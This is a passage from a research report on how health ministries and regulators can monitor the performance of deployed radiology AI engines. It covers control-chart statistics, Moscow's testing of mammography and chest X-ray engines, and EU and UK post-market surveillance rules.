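The formula assumes that every hospital has the same underlying rate and that only chance separates them. In practice a cancer centre will always have more flags than a community clinic. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion, and a plot that ignores it marks too many hospitals as unusual. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compare ways to allow for it. One is a hierarchical model, which treats the hospitals'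 true rates as varying around a national average:

total variance = chance variance + variance between hospitals

Suppose the true flag rates of the 20 hospitals have a standard deviation of 15 per 1,000. For a hospital with 1,000 scans, the total standard deviation is √(9.16² + 15²), or 17.6, and the limits widen to about 40 and 145. The hospital that jumped from 92.5 to 135 is now inside the limits, even though its new rate is very unusual for that hospital.

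A ministry therefore needs to compare each hospital with its own past and with other hospitals. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) calls these local and relative monitoring. Local monitoring detects the jump to 135. Relative monitoring can also detect a hospital whose threshold has been wrong since installation, even though its own chart would look steady.

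The choice of method affects which hospitals look unusual. Pavlou and colleagues applied three methods to deaths after heart surgery at 41 hospitals, after correcting the simplest one for overdispersion. The methods identified three outliers in total, but all three methods agreed on only one. For procedures to open blocked heart arteries at 88 hospitals, they identified seven outliers and agreed on two. Leaving out the correction added several more outliers.

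A hierarchical model also lets small hospitals borrow strength from the others. It estimates a hospital's true rate as a weighted average:

estimate = w × hospital's own rate + (1 − w) × national rate

w = variance between hospitals ÷ total variance

If a clinic flags 15 of its 100 scans, or 150 per 1,000, w is only 0.21 and the estimate is about 105. For a hospital with the same rate but 1,000 scans, w is 0.73 and the estimate is 134. This adjustment keeps the ministry from overreacting to a few extra flags, but it can also hide a clinic where something is wrong. In simulations of deaths at Norwegian hospitals, *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* found that every method was likely to miss small hospitals with unusual results. Pooling several months of scans, or grouping clinics that use the same engine and scanner, would help more than a better formula.

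When there are few hospitals, one hospital's bad result can also distort the average that the others are compared with. Massachusetts has few hospitals that perform heart surgery, so its analysts rerun their hierarchical model, leaving out each hospital in turn, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*. A ministry with 20 hospitals could do the same.

Hospitals within the limits may still differ from one another. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a Dutch study of intensive care units, found that systematic differences may remain among units within the limits.

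### Three thousand charts a week

A ministry tracking three signals (confidence, flag rate and input drift) for 50 engines in each of 20 hospitals would have 3,000 charts to check every week. Even if nothing had changed, limits at three standard deviations would produce about 8 false alarms a week, and tests at the 5% level would produce 150. If each false alarm took half a day to investigate, 8 would take four working days a week, but 150 would require 15 full-time investigators.

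These figures assume that the ministry has estimated the ordinary variation correctly. If the real weekly standard deviation of the flag count is 14 instead of the formula's 9.16, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are at about two. If the limits on all 3,000 charts were too narrow by the same proportion, the 8 false alarms would rise to about 150.

The Bonferroni correction would keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, but it would raise the upper limit for the X-ray engine from 120 to 132 flags. The hospital whose expected count is 135 would then trigger an alarm in only about six weeks out of ten.

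False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the share of signals that are false, which suits a ministry that can afford to investigate some false alarms. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* sets out the steps. The analyst calculates a p-value for each of the m charts, sorts them from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable share of false signals, q, and finds the largest k for which

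k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k ÷ m) × q

The ministry treats the k charts with the smallest p-values as signals. With 3,000 charts and q set at 10%, the limit for the 20th smallest p-value is 0.00067. If that p-value is 0.0005, and no larger p-value meets its own limit, the ministry investigates 20 charts and should expect at most about two of them to be false alarms. This holds if the charts are independent or tend to move together.

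*Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* flagged 15 units as unusually good or bad using ordinary 95% limits. Controlling the false-discovery rate at 5% reduced this to seven, all with unusually high death rates.

One drawback is that the limit changes every week with the data, which is hard to explain to a hospital. England's health regulator had this problem when it began scanning death rates in 2007, using up to 200,000 CUSUM charts at a time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, several of whom worked on the system, report that keeping false signals below 10% usually led to a p-value limit near 0.001, so the regulator adopted that as a fixed limit. On 3,000 charts, this limit would give about three false alarms a week.

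Tiered alarms reduce the work further. The English researchers describe a lower "alert" limit and a higher "alarm" limit on the same chart. For stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that later became notorious for poor care, the chart would have given an alert in the third quarter of 2007 and an alarm in the first quarter of 2008. For AI engines, an alert could be an automatic message asking the hospital to check for a new scanner or software version. An alarm could require the same chart to cross its limit two weeks in a row. Chance alone would cause this about once a year across all 3,000 charts, while the hospital with 135 expected flags would trigger it in most pairs of weeks.

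People still have to sort the signals. The English system produced 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, and the regulator pursued 42 of them with the hospitals after checking for faults in the data. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its signals on how it coded its records, but an investigation later found a sustained excess of deaths. A ministry should therefore check such explanations itself.

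### What each hospital should send

To make these comparisons, the ministry needs one record a week for each engine at each hospital:

| Field | Why the ministry needs it |
|---|---|
| Hospital, week, engine and maker | To match like with like |
| Software version | To separate an update from a local problem |
| Threshold | To explain a change in flags that a hospital caused by moving the threshold |
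| Scans eligible, sent, processed, failed, declined and flagged | To find where scans drop out |
| Histogram of scores in 20 steps | To calculate confidence and test for drift |
| Results accepted and overridden | To follow how staff respond |
| The same counts by age band, sex and scanner model | To find changes that affect one group |
| Audit results: how staff chose the sample, and the numbers of right and wrong answers | To measure accuracy |

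For 50 engines and 20 hospitals, this comes to 1,000 records a week, which is a small database. If an engine's version or threshold changes midweek, the hospital should start a new record, because a combined record would not accurately describe the engine before or after the change.

Hospitals should send counts and let the ministry calculate the percentages. Suppose one hospital's AI raises 400 flags, of which 200 are correct, and another's raises 20, of which 2 are correct. Their positive predictive values are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but the correct combined figure is 202 out of 420, or 48%. *Towards an Analytical System for Supervising Fairness, Robustness, and Dataset Shifts* describes a monitoring system that stores counts of right and wrong answers and histograms of probabilities so that analysts can add them up across any period or group of patients.

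The *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024), version 2.1 of the data standard for an existing registry, requires ten items for each result, including the maker, model, software version and the platform that runs the engine. These data are enough to compare an engine's answers with radiologists' reports. However, the standard has no separate field for a score or threshold, and the result can simply be "Present", so a ministry could not use the data to follow confidence. Age, sex, race and ethnicity are optional, so a ministry might not be able to check whether the engine had become worse for older patients.

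### Central or federated collection

In central collection, hospitals send data on individual cases to one database, whereas a federated system such as FAMOS collects only totals.

| | Central collection | Federated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A single breach could expose cases from every hospital | Case data stay in the hospital, but very small counts may still identify a patient |
| Auditability | The ministry can recalculate any figure and ask new questions of old data | The ministry depends on each hospital's software and stored records |
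| Cost | A large secure database and staff to run it | Software to install and maintain at every hospital |

Assess-AI is mostly centralized. Software at the hospital removes names and other identifiers but keeps the scan date, and the hospital can inspect the data before sending it. The registry then uses commercial language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports. ACR calls the results "surrogate ground truth" because the models can make mistakes. The fee is $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the numbers of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 to register. The ICE Community reports that hospitals can investigate cases of disagreement locally, where they still have the full records.

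The United States chose a federated design for its national network for monitoring all kinds of medical devices. NESTcc (2023), the centre that coordinates the network, asked for a central hub that sends analyses to health systems, which run them behind their own firewalls and return totals. When a possible problem appears, the FDA can ask for individual patient records with the names removed.

This combination would suit most ministries, because weekly totals are enough for the charts and investigators need individual cases only after a signal. Hospitals must keep those cases long enough, however, and one of the two sites where Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS did not. The ministry can check the hospitals' software by sending each one an invented set of cases with known totals. It should also have hospitals merge very small groups before reporting them, because a count of one 95-year-old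 woman with a flagged scan may be enough to identify her.

### When a vendor withholds the scores

Without confidence scores, a ministry can't produce the histogram or any estimate based on those scores. It can still compare flag rates, failures and overrides between hospitals and versions, which would be enough to detect the faulty update at 12 hospitals.

A vendor may object that a competitor could use the scores to copy its engine. The concern is reasonable for exact scores attached to images, but much weaker for 20 weekly totals with no images. The ministry can collect only the totals and leave the exact scores inside the hospital. It also has more bargaining power than any one hospital, because it can require the histogram in a contract covering all 20 hospitals. For engines already in use, it may have to wait until the contract is due for renewal or pay for separate models that read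 the same scans.

### When the figures become a target

Hospitals may change what they report if the ministry rewards or punishes them for it. If it penalises a high override rate, staff may accept results they doubt. If it penalises unusual flag rates, a hospital can move its threshold until the rate looks normal. A hospital judged on the share of eligible scans processed can narrow its definition of "eligible".

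A hospital can also miss a target because of chance variation in its counts. In 2004 the British government decided to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and set each English hospital trust a target based on its count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before the baseline year, only 23 in the baseline year, and then 40, 41 and 38, so it missed its target three years running. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend baselines that cover several periods. Infections did halve nationally by 2008, so a ministry need not avoid targets altogether. They are safer for things that hospitals control, such as how quickly staff repair a broken connection, than for flag rates or overrides.

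Random checks make false reporting riskier. England's regulator used to ask trusts to declare whether they met its standards, then compared the declarations with other data. It inspected the 10% of trusts that looked most doubtful and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors found that 26% of the declarations they checked in the doubtful group were wrong, compared with 13% in the random sample. The data helped the regulator choose whom to inspect, but they missed many problems. A ministry that audited engines only after a signal could not tell how many problems it was missing.

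### Lessons from device surveillance in the United States

The US device network has taken far longer to build than its planners hoped. In 2012, Congress ordered the FDA to set one up. According to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the coordinating centre opened in 2016 and had a working data system by 2021. By April 2024 it had approached 14 possible partners for active surveillance and signed up one. The FDA planned to begin with two kinds of device by the end of that year.

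Money was one obstacle. The FDA estimated the cost at $8 million a year and planned to spend $5 million from its existing budget. Congress did not grant the extra $3 million the FDA requested, and the device industry refused to let the agency use industry fees. Each partner would cost between $600,000 and $1 million a year, so 20 hospitals at that price would cost $12 million to $20 million a year. A ministry should pay much less, because it would collect weekly totals rather than the detailed health records the partners provide.

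The other obstacle was that hospitals often don't record which device they used on a patient. When the device identifier was missing, researchers in pilot projects spent much longer finding the right patients, and sometimes could not find enough of them to continue. The same problem could arise with AI engines if hospitals record a product's name but not its version. The FDA can make manufacturers put an identifier on a device, but it cannot make hospitals record it. A ministry that runs its own hospitals can require both, and this is easiest before the engine is installed.

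## What happened when a city health department monitored its AI services?

Missing device records are less of a problem for Moscow's health department, because scans from all its clinics pass through one computer system, which also sends them to AI engines and stores the results. The department has compared competing engines on live scans since 2020. It reports that the engines have become more accurate and less prone to faults, but nearly all the evidence comes from the department itself.

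### One system for the whole city

The department's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine runs the programme, which the city calls an experiment. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, an article on one of the competing engines, traces the programme's legal basis to a city resolution of November 2019. The shared system, called URIS, connects about 2,000 imaging machines. In a promotional account, HealthManagement (2026) reports that radiologists can use more than 60 AI services and that the engines have processed nearly 18 million scans.

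When a clinic takes a mammogram, URIS sends an anonymised copy to an engine. The engine returns the images with suspicious areas marked, a draft report and a score for the probability of disease. A radiologist then reads the scan and writes the final report.

*A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* describes an early round in which each engine had to handle live chest X-rays for a month. The centre gave the competitors no labelled X-rays for training, to keep them from tuning their engines to particular hospitals.

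The centre's staff have published detailed histories of two mammography engines. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) covers Celsus, and *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2026) covers an engine made by Third Opinion. Both makers had a financial reason to do well, because the city's compulsory health insurance began paying for AI readings of mammograms in January 2023.

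### Seven stages of testing

Vasiliev and Vlazimirsky (2023), in *Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics*, divide the process into seven stages. For a mammography engine they work like this:

1. Self-testing: the maker tries out the engine in a laboratory setting.
2. Functional testing: a radiologist checks on four examinations that the engine produces everything the centre requires.
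3. Calibration testing: the centre measures accuracy on 100 examinations with known diagnoses.
4. Technological monitoring: the centre counts faults in the engine's output on live scans.
5. Clinical monitoring: an expert radiologist judges a sample of the engine's answers.
6. Feedback: radiologists who use the engine record whether they agree with it.
7. Refinement: the maker updates the engine, and repeats the calibration test if the update changes how the engine works.

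Functional testing is quick and can still find serious faults. Third Opinion's engine only partly processed one of its four examinations. Celsus marked its findings in colours that are hard to tell apart on the monochrome screens radiologists use for mammograms.

The third stage measures an engine's AUC, sensitivity and specificity, and the centre picks the best threshold after seeing the scores. Despite its name, the stage does not test whether the engine's confidence is well calibrated.

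Feedback is the least informative stage. In the Celsus study, 33 radiologists voluntarily sent 8,406 responses and agreed with the engine in 79.2% of them. They could only choose "agree" or "disagree", so the figure does not separate false alarms from missed cancers.

### What counts as a defect

A technological defect is a fault in the engine's output, as distinct from a wrong diagnosis. Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device*, treat these as critical:

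- distorted images, such as a cropped area of interest, brightness that staff cannot correct, or marks outside the organ
- failed analysis, such as no result, unread images or the wrong view
- missing or contradictory text, including a missing warning that a specialist must confirm the result
- processing that takes longer than a doctor would need

They class a missing software version as non-critical, although a ministry would need it to trace a faulty update.

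No more than 10% of the scans tested are allowed to have defects. Between September and November 2021, an average of 13% had them, and the most common were missing interpretations and marks outside the organ.

The centre can apply this limit more reliably with a larger sample. An engine with a true defect rate of 15% has a 40% chance of staying within the limit in a sample of 20 scans, and a 13% chance in a sample of 80. The two mammography studies avoid this problem by counting defects on every examination. But they count only examinations with no result and those in which the engine read just some of the four standard images, so a person still has to look for marks outside the breast.

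Zinchenko and Arzamasov (2023), in *Technological defects in software based on artificial intelligence*, add trends for two types of scan:

| Scans | Period | Scans checked | Change in defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, two engines | 2021 | 14 samples of 20 | Downward trend |
| Brain CT, one engine | 2022–2023 | 12 samples of 80 | Downward trend |
| Mammograms, Celsus | March 2021 to December 2022 | About 593,000 | 9.0% to 1.0% |
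| Mammograms, Third Opinion | 25 months | About 429,000 | 3.0% to 0.8% |

All four trends point the same way, but no comparable group of engines ran without monitoring. Makers would probably have fixed some early faults without it. Clinics may also account for part of the improvement, because the Celsus study traces defects partly to misconfigured mammography machines and technicians who entered the wrong settings.

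Averages across the whole programme would be even harder to interpret. In the slides *AI Technologies in Healthcare*, the centre's deputy director, Vladzymyrskyy (2025), counts more than 200 AI services over five years and just over 50 in use. If the worst services leave the programme, the average defect rate falls even if none of the others has improved.

### One expert and 80 scans a month

For clinical monitoring, an expert radiologist scores the engine's answer on each sampled examination, once for the location of the findings and once for their interpretation:

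| Expert's verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 |
| Some findings missed | 0.5 |
| False alarm | 0.25 |
| Disease missed | 0 |

The clinical score is the average of the two results, as a percentage. An engine could miss disease in 15 of 80 examinations and still score above 80%, since being right on the other 65 would give it 81%.

The centre reviewed 20 randomly chosen Celsus examinations a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022, when it had more staff. The 2022 sample covered about one examination in 440. Reviewing 60 engines this way would take roughly one full-time post. At two minutes a scan, 80 scans a month for each engine would take 160 hours a month.

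This sampling is a weak way to find missed disease, however. Zinchenko and colleagues fill three-quarters of each defect sample with scans the engine flagged, because those have more output to check. The clinical samples for Third Opinion's engine had the same 75:25 split. In the running X-ray example, a sample of 80 would contain 20 unflagged scans, and the expert would find a missed patient about once every nine months.

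The score also depends on who gives it. In the 15th month of the Celsus study, a new expert took over and the score fell. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the fall to the change of expert, but the maker installed a major update in the same month, which could also have caused it. Having both experts score the same 80 examinations would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Experts reviewed the Third Opinion engine only at the start and end of monitoring and after updates, in six of the 25 months. A decline between reviews could have gone unnoticed if the engine was still producing complete results.

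### Two engines that improved

These are the results of each calibration test:

| Test | Celsus: AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Third Opinion: AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% | 0.83 | 84% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% | 0.78 | 78% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% | 0.84 | 86% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% | 0.89 | 88% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% | 0.89 | 90% | 81% |
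| 6 | – | – | – | 0.87 | 81% | 81% |
| 7 | – | – | – | 0.92 | 88% | 91% |

After its first test, Celsus's maker expanded the training data, improved the image processing and replaced part of the neural network. Third Opinion's sensitivity fell between its fifth and sixth tests. The drop shows why each major update needs its own test, though there were too few cases to establish that the update caused it.

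Half of the 100 women in each test had disease, so a rise in sensitivity from 84% to 88% means that Third Opinion's engine found disease in two more women, which could easily be chance. The rise in its specificity from 70% to 91% is more convincing because it means about ten fewer false alarms among 50 healthy women.

Two features of the test make the engines look better than they are. The centre chooses the threshold on the same 100 cases it uses to measure accuracy, so the threshold suits those cases better than it would suit new ones. It also reused the Celsus test set after sending the maker a report on each result, which lets a maker gradually fit an engine to the test. The set is now public, which makes it less useful for testing new engines. A hidden set that the centre partly replaced each year would be better.

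After Third Opinion's engine entered the insurance scheme, software compared the engine's answers with the radiologists' on 547,909 mammograms over nine months. The engine and the radiologists disagreed critically on an average of 0.08% of examinations, or about 440. An expert reviewed these and on average agreed with the engine on 32.2% and with the radiologist on 49.9%.

This comparison covers every patient, and experts review only the disputed cases, so it is the part of the programme most worth copying. But it misses every cancer that both readers overlook, and automation bias could lower the disagreement rate because the engine reads first. The 49.9% comes only from disputed cases, so it cannot show how much radiologists differ in general, although Vasilev and colleagues treat it as a sign of that.

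Neither study shows whether women were better off. The Celsus study did not record how many cancers screening found, how many women were recalled or how many cancers appeared between screening rounds. The Third Opinion study did not formally assess patient outcomes either. HealthManagement reports that the city now finds 80% of breast cancers at an early stage, but the magazine gives no earlier figure for comparison, and clinics also got new mammography machines.

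The centre may already have the data to calculate Celsus's sensitivity on hundreds of thousands of real examinations. It used the Moscow Cancer Registry to confirm diagnoses for the Celsus test set, and the women whom Celsus assessed in 2021 and 2022 have now had about four years or more of follow-up. The calculation depends on whether the centre can still link these women's scores to the registry.

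### The maturity matrix and the limits

The centre publishes a chart called the maturity matrix, which it plans to update every quarter. It places each engine by its defect rate and its AUC on live scans:

| | More than 10% defects | Up to 10% defects |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.81 or more | Good diagnosis, technical decline | High potential |
| AUC below 0.81 | Low potential | Technically stable, stagnant diagnosis |

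This lets a hospital see whether an engine's main weakness is technical or diagnostic. Bizcommunity describes a different rating from the centre that adds up points for agreement with radiologists, correct location, freedom from defects and speed. Because these points form a single total, an engine can offset missed disease with speed.

Moscow's matrix cannot show that a threshold is badly set, because changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Google's mammography engine recommended far too many recalls in London despite a high AUC, and it would have appeared among the best engines on the matrix. Adding each engine's flag rate would reveal this kind of fault.

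When an engine breaks a limit, the centre sends the engine's maker a report and recommends an update. An engine in testing must reach an AUC of about 0.8, and its results may not fall more than 10% below the maker's claims. To enter routine care, Third Opinion's engine also needed a defect rate below 10% and a clinical score above 80%.

The centre seems to have applied these limits loosely. Third Opinion's engine passed its third test although its specificity was 11.4% below the maker's claim. The study presents entry into the insurance scheme as the final step, but dates it to June 2023, only six months after testing began. The engine's clinical score averaged 72.46% over the whole period, rising from 54.38% to 80.36%, so the engine may have entered the scheme before it reached 80%.

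The programme can also impose stronger penalties. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* mentions products that the programme had suspended or discontinued. The two mammography studies do not explain how long an engine may exceed a limit before the programme suspends it, or when the programme stops paying its maker. Another ministry could copy Moscow's measurements from these studies, but would have to write its own penalty rules.

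### Sorting chest X-rays without a radiologist

In May 2024 the city began a pilot in which AI engines sort routine chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal". Most people who have these X-rays are healthy, and the pilot aims to save radiologists from reading healthy people's X-rays. The centre sets the engines to the highest possible sensitivity and accepts many false alarms as a result.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) covers 575,549 examinations sorted by three engines. The engines called 315,491 of them (54.8%) normal. There were 290 clinically significant errors, or 0.05% of all examinations. All of these errors were among the X-rays called normal, so the more useful error rate is about one in 1,090 of those X-rays.

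Expert checks found 411 missed abnormalities, including minor ones such as healed fractures. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, report that 266 of the 290 significant misses were areas of dense lung tissue or small nodules, which can be signs of pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour. They describe the checks only as staged expert reviews. If the experts did not re-read every X-ray called normal, the true number of misses is higher.

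Accounts also differ on whether the engines worked autonomously. HealthManagement reports that a "normal" result goes straight into the patient's record. Bazhin and colleagues write that radiologists had read and reported the X-rays as the law requires, and that the AI results did not affect care. The two accounts may describe different phases of the work. The difference matters because an autonomous engine needs a separate audit.

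The centre's own review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), lists the Moscow engines with a sensitivity of 99.9%, a specificity of 100% and no false alarms, so all 260,058 people with an "abnormal" result would have had an abnormality. Vladzymyrskyy's slides give a specificity of 60–70%, which would make between 135,000 and 210,000 of those results false alarms. The review also covers a study of 1.3 million X-rays at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates, which recorded 354,308 false alarms and a sensitivity of 96.2%. The reviewers, several of whom had co-written the Moscow study, rated its risk of bias as low.

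Sensitivity to serious disease is harder to establish because it depends on how many people had the disease. If 1% of those examined (about 5,755 people) had a clinically significant abnormality, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 95%. If 10% had one, the same number of misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5%.

Bazhin and colleagues gave a second engine the 411 cases that the first had missed. It caught 130 of them, including 74 of the 290 clinically significant ones. One engine caught more than a third of the cases it received, while another missed all 53 of its cases. This is strong evidence that engines tend to miss the same cases. It also contradicts the prediction in the centre's review that double reading would completely remove clinically significant errors, since 216 of the 290 remained.

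### Which of the three signals Moscow watches

Moscow relies mainly on fault counts, samples reviewed by experts and comparisons with radiologists. The Celsus study doesn't report how the engine's confidence changed over time, although URIS receives a score for every examination. Neither mammography study describes an automatic test for drift in the images. The centre tracks decision volume more closely, counting missing and incomplete results every month. It could also plot the share of X-rays that each engine labels normal, since a sudden rise might mean that the engine had begun to miss disease.

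The centre has done some work on input data. Borisov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of the capabilities of algorithms for automated quality assurance*, found that many chest X-ray files contain wrong values in the fields that describe the image. They propose programs to check these fields before an engine reads the scan. These checks would catch faulty files but not gradual drift.

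Moscow's published work does not describe a system that monitors all three signals centrally. Elsewhere, FAMOS and the American College of Radiology's registry cover some of the signals but not engines' confidence, and no ministry runs either programme. Another government may have a system that covers all three without having published its results. It would have few results to compare with its own, because the scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls the evidence on specific monitoring methods "sparse and heterogeneous".

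## What monitoring do laws require, and what are regulators building?

Moscow's health department sees routine results from its AI engines because every clinic's scans pass through the department's computer system. Regulators elsewhere mostly don't see such results. In the European Union, Britain, the United States and India, the law puts the main duty to monitor on the engine's maker, which must collect data on its product and report serious problems to the regulator. None of these four jurisdictions requires hospitals to send the regulator regular figures on confidence, decision volume or drift.

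| | Who must collect data | What the regulator receives without asking | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device rules | The maker | Serious incidents, and significant rises in other incidents | Surveillance plans and periodic safety reports |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | The maker, with logs kept by hospitals | Breaches of fundamental rights | Monitoring plans and logs |
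| Great Britain | The maker; hospitals list their imaging software | Serious incidents, and significant rises in other incidents | Safety reports and hospital inventories |
| United States | The maker; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Extra studies of some devices |
| India | The maker or importer | Unexpected serious adverse events | The licence holder's records |

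These duties apply only to products that count as medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care. In Britain, some software that only transcribes or summarises consultations falls outside the device rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Hospitals that use such software must decide for themselves what to check.

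### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a maker must plan how it will monitor its device and do so for as long as the device is on the market. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write a periodic safety update report every one or two years, depending on the risk class. The report includes sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. For an AI engine, usage frequency is a rough measure of decision volume, but a yearly total for all customers would not reveal that one hospital's portable X-ray machine stopped sending scans in March. For most engines, the maker gives the report to its notified body, the certification organisation that assessed the device before sale, and national regulators see it only if they ask.

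Serious incidents must be reported directly to the regulator within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died. The regulation's definition of an incident includes deterioration in a device's performance. A fall in the X-ray engine's sensitivity could therefore count as an incident before anyone has identified a harmed patient, but only if someone has measured it.

Article 88 of the regulation adds trend reporting. The maker states in advance how often it expects less serious incidents and must tell the regulator if they become significantly more frequent or severe in a way that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Trend reporting resembles a control chart, except that it counts incidents people have noticed instead of everything the engine has done.

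That difference matters a lot for missed disease. Suppose the 20 hospitals in the X-ray example together miss 100 diseased patients a week, and staff later recognise 2% of these misses and report them to the maker, or about 104 a year. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one hospital, the engine misses 260 more patients there over the year, but the maker receives only about 5 more reports. That increase would not be significant, because chance alone moves the yearly count by about 10. If a bad update caused the same fall at all 20 hospitals, the maker would eventually receive about 52 reports a quarter instead of 26. A trend test should detect that, but only after doctors had found the missed disease by other means.

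Article 72 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the maker of a high-risk system, a category that includes most AI medical devices, to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Some of the data may come from hospitals. Under Article 26, a hospital must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, tell the maker about risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a jump in flags but much too short to check missed breast cancers against a registry. Regulators can ask for the monitoring plan and the logs but do not receive them routinely. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because the device rules already cover harm to health.

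These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, gives the new starting dates in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* as August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products and December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so an AI system that sorts emergency patients might fall under the earlier date.

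Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. An X-ray engine that a hospital installs in 2027 and never changes could run for years outside Article 72, although the device rules would still cover it. The exemption is awkward because new scanners and new patients can make an engine less accurate even if its software stays the same.

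The overlap between the two laws remains contentious. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) points out that medical technologies must still meet parallel requirements under both. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the revision of those rules to be the main forum for resolving the overlap.

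### Britain's current rules

Britain tightened its surveillance rules for medical devices in June 2025. Makers that sell in England, Scotland or Wales must have a surveillance plan. They must report serious incidents to the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), within 15 days, and must also report significant rises in other incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

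Hospitals have fewer legal duties. The regulations on medical radiation require them to keep an inventory of equipment, including software that helps staff read X-ray images, and to provide it to inspectors on request. The inventory shows which engines a hospital has, but not how well they work. It would be more useful in a national database, where the MHRA could see at once which hospitals had an engine found to be faulty.

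Staff and patients can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. HTN (2026), a British health technology news site, reports that respondents to an official inquiry complained of under-reporting, inconsistent reporting and low awareness of the scheme. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the same evidence, notes that manufacturers wanted guidance on how incident reporting should work.

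Some AI products also reach hospitals with very little scrutiny. The inquiry found that many makers classify their own products as Class I, the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of how these products affect patients.

### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare ran the inquiry. The MHRA set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body without legal powers, and over a year it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced the commission's 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. According to HTN, the commission's central argument is that current rules suit products a regulator can assess reliably at one point in time, while AI products change quickly and perform differently in different places.

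Several recommendations concern monitoring:

- more regular reports on how AI devices perform
- a process for makers to report performance degradation and emerging risks
- surveillance in proportion to a device's risks, its benefits and the uncertainty about both
- a way to identify each device in use, including its software version
- a public search tool for safety information, including adverse incidents

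Performance reports would be the biggest change, because they would not depend on someone noticing a fault. Their value will depend on which measures the MHRA chooses. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when the number of missed patients doubles, and a maker cannot calculate sensitivity without diagnoses from hospitals.

A further weakness of degradation reports is that they must come from the company with the most to lose. The Commission also recommended fines for makers that break the rules, but fines deter concealment only if the regulator can discover a decline another way, such as through a ministry's comparison of hospitals.

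Version tracking may be the cheapest of these ideas and one of the most useful. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes the recommendation's call for "clear traceability throughout a device's lifecycle". The MHRA could then compare hospitals using the old version of an engine with those using the new one, which is the simplest way to recognise a bad update.

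The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new engine under close supervision and strict limits until it had proved safe and effective in practice, and its maker could then get a fuller authorisation. HTN adds that the early stage might be limited to hospitals that have shown they are ready for AI.

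In the running example, four such hospitals would see about 200 diseased patients a week, so they would take about ten days to see the roughly 280 needed to check that sensitivity had not fallen by 5 points or more. Labelling would take longer, because finding those 280 patients by re-reading a random sample means reading 5,600 scans, or about 187 hours of a radiologist's time at two minutes per scan. Results from four well-prepared hospitals might also be better than those from a small clinic with older scanners, so the checks should continue after the fuller authorisation.

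The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance commits ministers to act, but makers and hospitals have no new legal duties until the government changes the rules. The MHRA has so far announced three steps, which Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) describes:

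- Phase 3 of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and makers try out regulatory methods on real products, will test ways to monitor engines after deployment.
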